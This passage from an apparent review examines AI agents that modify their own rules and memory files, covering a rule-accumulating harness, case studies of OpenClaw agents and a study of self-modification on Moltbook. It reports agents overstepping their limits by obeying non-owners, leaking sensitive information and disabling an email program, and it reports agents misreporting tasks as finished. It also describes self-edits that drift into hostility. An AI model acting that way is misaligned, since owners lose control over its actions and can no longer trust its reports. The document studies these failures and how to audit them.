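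Rules that pass individually can still do harm together. With GPT-5.6 Luna on the simulated apps, the agent with the harness led the unmodified agent by 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks but trailed it by 0.016 in the last, while the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the extra text may have distracted the model. The retest of the whole set did not prevent the decline because it replays only recorded failures and looks for larger drops in single cases. Such a decline is hard to revert because no single rule need be responsible, and 70 rules form 2,415 pairs that might conflict.

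The harness makes it easy to withdraw a rule, since each rule is a separate piece of text and the weights never change. But the experiments do not test whether behaviour returns to normal after a rule is withdrawn. A provisional rule also affects real work during the three-session test. If the purchasing agent tried out a higher limit, the harness could withdraw the limit but not the orders already placed under it. Running the agent with the harness cost 1.72 times as much as running it alone, and tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

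### Deployed agents that edit their own files

Researchers running an experiment know what changed and when, but with a deployed agent, someone has to reconstruct this afterwards, often without a record of who wrote what.

Shapira and colleagues spent two weeks studying OpenClaw agents that could run commands, send email and edit their own files. In the eleven main case studies, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it responded to a dispute about confidentiality by disabling its email program. It did not properly verify that the sensitive information was gone.

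In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they had not. So if the owner tells the purchasing agent to forget that she approves of expensive chairs, its reply that it has done so is not good evidence that the edit has been reverted. She has to look in the memory files and then test what it buys.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often they happen in normal use, since the researchers were looking for them. They also don't show what agents do to themselves when left alone, because people started most of the agents' actions and the agents rarely used their scheduled check-ins to pursue goals independently. When an agent got stuck during setup, the researchers sometimes used a separate coding agent to repair its machine, and they upgraded OpenClaw halfway through the study. A change in an agent's behaviour during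 those two weeks could therefore have come from its own edits, another agent's repairs or the new software.

In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) looked for self-modification in public posts on Moltbook. The dataset covers the site's first twelve days and contains 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments. Lewis calls a system autoreflective if it recognises that its environment acts on it, describes its own architecture, draws conclusions about its state from that description, and incorporates the results into itself. Only the last criterion requires the system to change.

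Lewis argues that three agents meet all four criteria, and first uses timing to rule out human typists. For example, an agent called eudaemon_0 published two comments of more than 700 characters less than a millisecond apart. The timing is good evidence that software posted the comments, but it doesn't show who wrote the agent's files. *When Agents Talk* (2026) emphasises that people write the files that govern Moltbook agents, so it treats harmful posts as possible evidence of an operator's instructions, not necessarily of the agent's own intent. Even an agent's musings about its identity may have a human source, because OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md describes the agent as "becoming someone".

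The best evidence for the fourth criterion concerns a borrowed idea. An agent called AI-Noon, which served a Muslim household, explained the *isnād*, the chain of narrators by which Islamic scholars judge whether a saying is authentic. Within hours eudaemon_0 was using ideas from AI-Noon, and it later applied the *isnād* to checking the origin of software and memories. Because this continued across sessions, Lewis infers that eudaemon_0 had stored the idea in its memory files or could find it in its own public posts. Lewis then concludes that eudaemon_0 had modified its memory files, but did not inspect them, and the posts support only the first, broader inference. The difference matters to an owner because restoring all the agent's files will not remove an idea that it picks up again by rereading its posts.

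The idea also spread beyond any one owner's control. Other agents used the word *isnād* in 4,618 posts and comments, 69% of which named neither AI-Noon nor eudaemon_0. Anyone trying to withdraw a harmful rule that had spread this way would have few attributions to trace.

Agents' posts about their own changes are even weaker evidence. The agent SHAKEAI announced that eudaemon_0 had adopted its "Constitutional Core", and eudaemon_0 denied it six minutes later. The third agent in the study, void_watcher, accepted suggestions for a second version of a language it had designed, but no second version appeared. Lewis counts the acceptance as incorporation, but the posts show only that the agent agreed to a change. Public profiles are no better a guide, because a profile is apparently not the description an agent acts on. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 97.9% of Moltbook agents never posted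 in a community that matched the topic of their profile.

Inspecting the files themselves would give more direct evidence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) does this for OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, examining how much they change their memory and SOUL.md files and whether the changes make the agents easier to attack.

Wilson and colleagues cite Shambaugh (2026) for documented cases in which agents with permission to edit SOUL.md drifted in personality and became hostile. To blame a self-edit for hostile behaviour, an investigator would need a history of the file showing which lines the agent wrote and which its operator wrote. They would also need to know that the software loaded the agent's lines before the hostile act, and to test copies with and without those lines.
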